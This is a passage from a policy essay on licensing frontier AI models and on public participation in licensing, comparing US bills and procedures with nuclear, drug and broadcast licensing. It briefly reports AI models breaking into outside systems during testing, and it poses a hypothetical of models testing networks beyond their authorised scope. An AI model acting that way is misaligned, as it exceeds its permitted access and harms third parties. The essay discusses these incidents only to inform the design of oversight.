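But neither result has much bearing on the safety of AI. The Tucson developer went on with its plans for the same land outside the city limits, and Microsoft said it would look for another site nearby. If a company is building ten equal data centres and opponents delay one by a year, the company has 10% less new capacity for that year, and may make up some of it by renting. The delay would affect a harmless medical model as much as a dangerous one. The company also can't end the dispute by making its models safer, because the permits are about water, noise and land.

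Opponents who care mainly about AI therefore have a reason to press whatever local objection the law allows. Kagan described the same behaviour in opponents of highways. This tactic can also lead officials to suspect that people with a real complaint about their wells are actually objecting to AI.

### The case for managing without hearings

Critics of AI have changed companies' behaviour without a licensing forum, so someone could reasonably conclude that they don't need one. In May 2024, after reporters revealed that OpenAI could take back departing employees' shares if they criticised the company, it released former staff from the agreements that allowed this. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls within weeks, sooner than a reactor licensing board might decide whether a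 contention was admissible.

In both cases, though, the harm had already happened, and the public could easily understand it. Critics have achieved much less by warning about dangers that haven't yet caused harm, which reactor hearings exist to address in advance.

A better argument against licensing hearings is that they are slow. If the NRC's standard track had applied to GPT-5.6, and notice had been given on 25 June 2026, the day OpenAI's staged release was reported, the board's target for finishing would be 14 March 2027. OpenAI already has newer models. A hearing on each model would either delay its release for most of a year or produce careful findings when few people still used it.

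That is a strong objection to hearings on individual models, but many safety problems persist from one model to the next. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The contractor that ran Meta's test said the incident involved the same kind of mistake in setting up the test environment that Anthropic had reported a week earlier. A board could have spent 262 days examining how companies contain the models they test, and its findings would still have applied to the next model.

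## Proposals to license frontier AI, and the public's place in them

Congress could create a licensing forum for AI by requiring developers to get an agency's approval before they release a model. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. That July, Anderljung and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discussed licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as one way to enforce safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a law with an independent licensing body. Of the three, it offered outsiders the most because it included a public database of models and incidents and would have let people sue over harms.

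Licensing then lost support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing, and that the federal government later opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. By December 2026, though, Congress had a licensing bill before it again.

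### Three bills and a company's draft

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is a full licensing bill. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, uses them. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

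Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

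| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over release | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government can block a dangerous model | Government can block a model only over an imminent risk of the listed kinds |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay |
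| State AI laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Some would lapse |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A large part of the problem is the word "imminent", which is also an obstacle for people trying to show standing. The word would probably exclude a small chance of catastrophe spread over several years.

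Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

State laws matter to outsiders because they currently provide most of the information outsiders get. Earlier federal proposals would have overridden many of these laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the summer, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode state AI laws. A Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would also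 have overridden state AI laws.

None of the bills is close to becoming law, and the new Congress would have to reintroduce any it wanted to pursue. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would take effect 18 months later, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

### What the July FRONTIER Act opened to comment

Trahan's bill began as a joint effort with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the revised version. Their original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows what a frontier AI law can offer the public without a hearing on any model.

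The proposal would license auditors rather than AI developers. An independent verification organisation would apply to the Commerce Department with a plan for assessing developers, and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts could advise on whether to grant or revoke its licence.

The bill requires the department to make "each regulation" under section 553 of title 5, which is the notice-and-comment procedure. Anyone could comment on the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, on how auditors qualify, and on which changes to a model are big enough to need a new risk assessment. The department would have 180 days to write each of these rules. If it spent 80 days on a proposal and allowed 30 for comments, it would have 70 left to read them, answer the significant ones and finish the rule. It might be tempted to skip the comment period by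 claiming good cause, though courts have often refused to accept a deadline as sufficient.

The comments could matter a great deal, because the bill has an unusually frank definition of acceptable risk. A developer must reduce the danger enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause an incident that kills a million people. Valuing a life at $13 million, close to the figure federal agencies use, gives these results:

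- If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives, or $1.3 billion, and the model passes.
- If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, or $130 billion, and it fails.
- The two sides balance at about 1 in 650.

Competent people could easily disagree about whether the chance is above or below 1 in 650. They could also reject the method, since a developer collects much of the benefit while strangers bear the risk. The AEC's licensing boards mostly refused to hear this kind of argument. Under the July bill, critics could make it in the rulemaking on how auditors should assess models, and the department would have to respond.

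Critics could also comment on the bill's coverage. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later substantial modifications (Representative Trahan's office, 2026). The clause gives the department power to raise that threshold by rule, but not to lower it. This seems backwards, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, which makes a dangerous model more likely to fall below the threshold as time passes.

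Large developers would also have to publish their safety frameworks, justify any significant change within 30 days, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following the frameworks. A critic could use this information much as the fishing club used the AEC staff's safety analysis. But because the auditor would be private, a critic who thought it had passed a dangerous model would have no agency decision to challenge in court.

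### What happens if Congress says nothing about procedure

Requiring a licence for frontier AI would not settle whether the public can take part in licensing decisions. AI licensing could follow the example of nuclear reactors, for which section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires hearings, or that of new drugs. The FDA normally keeps a drug application confidential until it approves the drug. It sometimes holds a public meeting of expert advisers where outsiders may speak for a few minutes, but nobody can intervene as a party.

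If a statute requires a licence but doesn't specify a procedure, the Administrative Procedure Act's default procedure applies, and the resulting process is closer to the drug approval model.

| What an outsider might want | What the Administrative Procedure Act provides by default |
|---|---|
| Notice that a developer has applied | Nothing |
| Comments on safety standards | Yes, if the agency issues them as binding rules and no exemption applies |
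| Comments on a particular model | Nothing |
| A formal hearing | Only if the statute calls for a decision "on the record" after a hearing |
| A chance to intervene | An interested person may "appear" where orderly business permits, which leaves the agency a lot of discretion |
| A petition | Anyone interested may ask for a rule, and must get brief reasons for a refusal |
| An appeal against an approval | Yes, for a person the approval injures |
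| An appeal against a refusal | Yes, and the developer can easily show an injury |
| Money | Nothing |

The right to appeal an approval would probably help rival developers more than critics. It looks better than what reactor opponents have, because any injured "person" can appeal, not just a party the agency has admitted. But a competing developer can point to lost sales, while someone who fears a catastrophe may not have standing. Without a hearing or a comment period, the record would also consist mostly of material from the developer and the agency.

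The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The public could comment if CAISI did this through a general rule, but might learn of it only afterwards if CAISI issued an order to one company.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Representative Jacobs's office, promises "strong government oversight and due process". In a licensing law, due process usually means the applicant's right to contest a refusal. Beyer said in the same announcement that the sponsors were still seeking advice from experts and safety leaders, so a group that wants a public docket can still ask for one. Such informal requests sometimes work. Representative Obernolte's office quotes Scott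 Peters, a co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, crediting researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill. It went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so anyone who waited for a formal invitation would have missed the chance.

### Should the proceeding be open?

The best reason to let outsiders take part in licensing is that the regulator and the applicant may end up on the same side, which was also Congress's reason in 1957. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States. A regulator with so few regular applicants would get to know them well and probably hire from them.

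Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest if the companies choose and pay them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, answers in a statement published by Capitol Releases that verifiers should compete and be accountable for real-world results. The July FRONTIER Act tried to create this accountability by taking away an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had warned the developer. That is a sensible incentive, but with catastrophic risks the proof may come too late. Letting an outsider challenge the audit before release would test it before the model could do harm.

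Outsiders also have useful knowledge. The engineers who clean up after an AI agent breaks into their systems may understand parts of the attack better than the developer does. Regulators need that help because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, a rule that every model must pass a test is only as good as the agency's ability to run the tests. But answering weak petitions takes CAISI employees' time away from testing.

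Legitimacy is harder to assess. People may accept a decision more readily if somebody has answered their objections, although Arnstein would warn that officials can use a hearing to win that acceptance while conceding little. The groups that want stronger laws have not made a public forum a priority. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to Senate leaders with minimum terms for a federal law: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. None of these would let the signatories question a developer about a model. In August, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) asked for a "public" framework, but mainly so that companies and their customers could understand the rules.

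Those who prefer closed proceedings can object that airing the evidence may itself be dangerous, a problem reactor licensing never faced to the same degree. The fishing club could publish its whole case about the flood of 1936 without making another flood more likely. But a critic who argues that a model can help build a biological weapon has to say which step it helps with. That evidence may be nearly as dangerous as the model, and redacting it might remove the only part worth arguing about. The objection applies much less to questions about how a company confines its models during tests or who reads the logs, and those questions have mattered in several of the worst incidents so far.

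Trade secrets are a more ordinary problem. Agencies already handle secret formulas and source code. The July FRONTIER Act anticipated rules that would make companies justify their redactions, but companies will redact more than necessary unless somebody checks.

Slowness looks like the biggest drawback of an NRC-style hearing. According to the Center for American Progress, the informal federal review of GPT-5.6 took about two weeks from the limited launch to the government's go-ahead, which Axios reported on 8 July. Even a three-month hearing would be a big change for the companies, and they would move some of the work abroad or lobby to abolish the hearings.

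The companies would also use the forum against each other. Brand-name drug makers have filed most of the petitions that could delay generic drugs, and an AI developer whose rival is about to launch a better model has at least as much to gain. It can afford experts who make its objections look serious, and sometimes those objections will be valid. An agency could require every petitioner to disclose who paid for the petition. That would not stop companies from filing against rivals, but it would help officials assess each petition.

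### The case against licensing at all

Some opponents object to licensing itself. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", an accusation that leading companies ask for rules that they can afford to follow but newcomers can't.

The arithmetic supports part of this. If testing and lawyers for one application cost $30 million, that is 0.3% of a $10 billion development budget but 30% of a $100 million one. The July FRONTIER Act dealt with this by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Representative Obernolte's office says this lets smaller firms spend their time building. But a small firm with a clever training method could build a dangerous model and escape those duties, so a legislature will struggle to both protect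 newcomers and cover every dangerous model.

Incumbents can benefit even when the rules exempt small firms, because they will know the officials and their existing practices will tend to become the standard. But this concern is about who writes the standards, and comments from academics and small developers would help address it.

Another objection is that officials may use licensing for reasons unrelated to safety. A government that can refuse a licence can punish a company whose executives criticise the president, or favour one whose executives don't. An open proceeding makes this harder, because officials have to publish their reasons and defend them in court. The present system, in which officials ask privately and companies agree, has no such protection. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect putting the administration's current approach into law. Anyone who dislikes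 that approach mainly for its secrecy might reasonably prefer the bill.

Opponents also point out that an American licence would not stop foreign developers from publishing models that anyone can download. That limits what licensing can achieve, though the most capable models currently come from American companies. A developer could also argue that a model is speech and that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring approval before publication. Courts have not settled to what extent that argument holds.

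### Designs that might work

Suppose a group of hospital security engineers finds that one company's models, when told to test a network, keep testing after they reach systems outside the test. The company is about to apply for a licence for its next model. Several existing procedures suggest how the engineers could present their evidence without a year of hearings.

The simplest approach is to argue about standards instead of individual models. The regulator would propose a rule on how developers must confine models that are testing networks, and engineers would submit comments with evidence. The rule might take a year, but it would cover every later model, and releases could continue in the meantime. The NRC handles shared problems this way, but a critic can find a question closed just when new evidence appears. The law would therefore need to let people reopen a standard quickly, perhaps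 by giving the agency 60 days to answer a petition backed by evidence.

For individual models, the engineers first need to know that an application exists. In chemical regulation, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical, and the EPA promptly publishes a notice. The public can see the file with the confidential parts removed, and the company has to justify most secrecy claims. An AI docket could work the same way, with the safety case, the list of tests and the developer's known incidents in the public version.

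Broadcasting law supplies a short form of objection. When someone applies for a station licence, the Federal Communications Commission must generally wait at least 30 days after giving public notice. During that time a party in interest can file a petition to deny, with specific facts and a sworn statement from somebody who knows them. If the commission grants the licence anyway, it must explain briefly why the petition failed. Applied to AI, the timetable might be:

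1. On day 0 the developer applies, and the agency posts the redacted file.
2. By day 14 the engineers file a petition that names the standard at issue, attaches their test results and discloses their funding.
3. By day 21 the developer answers.
4. By day 45 the agency rules and publishes its reasons, with a secret annex if necessary. The developer can then release the model unless the agency has found a real problem.

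The 45 days would fit within Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days. A developer could also apply while finishing its own tests, so the actual delay might be much shorter. An appeal should probably not hold up the release automatically, because a rival would then always appeal.

The engineers still could not see the redacted parts, but a public advocate with a security clearance could partly make up for that. Congress set up something similar in 2015, when it told the court that approves secret surveillance to keep a list of outside advisers, eligible for security clearances, whom the court can appoint to argue in important cases. An AI advocate would read the full file, put the engineers' questions to the developer and tell the agency whether the answers were adequate. A permanent office would suit this work better than a list, for the same reason that one helps in utility cases with short deadlines.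 The office would not cost much. If each of the five labs paid $2 million a year, it would have $10 million, several times the budget of a typical state consumer advocate.

Schiff, who wrote the licensing bill, has endorsed a related idea. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. A monitor could find problems that nobody outside had thought of but, unlike the advocate, would have no duty to pursue the engineers' complaint. But the engineers would have to trust an advocate who could not tell them what was in the file or, in some cases, even why their objection had failed.

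The harder problem is the 14 days. The engineers have never used the new model, so their petition would rest on what earlier models did. That evidence is good enough for a fault that persists from one model to the next, such as careless confinement. For a danger that first appears in the new model, they would need access before release. A licensing law could require developers to give that access to a few vetted outside teams that the developers do not choose.
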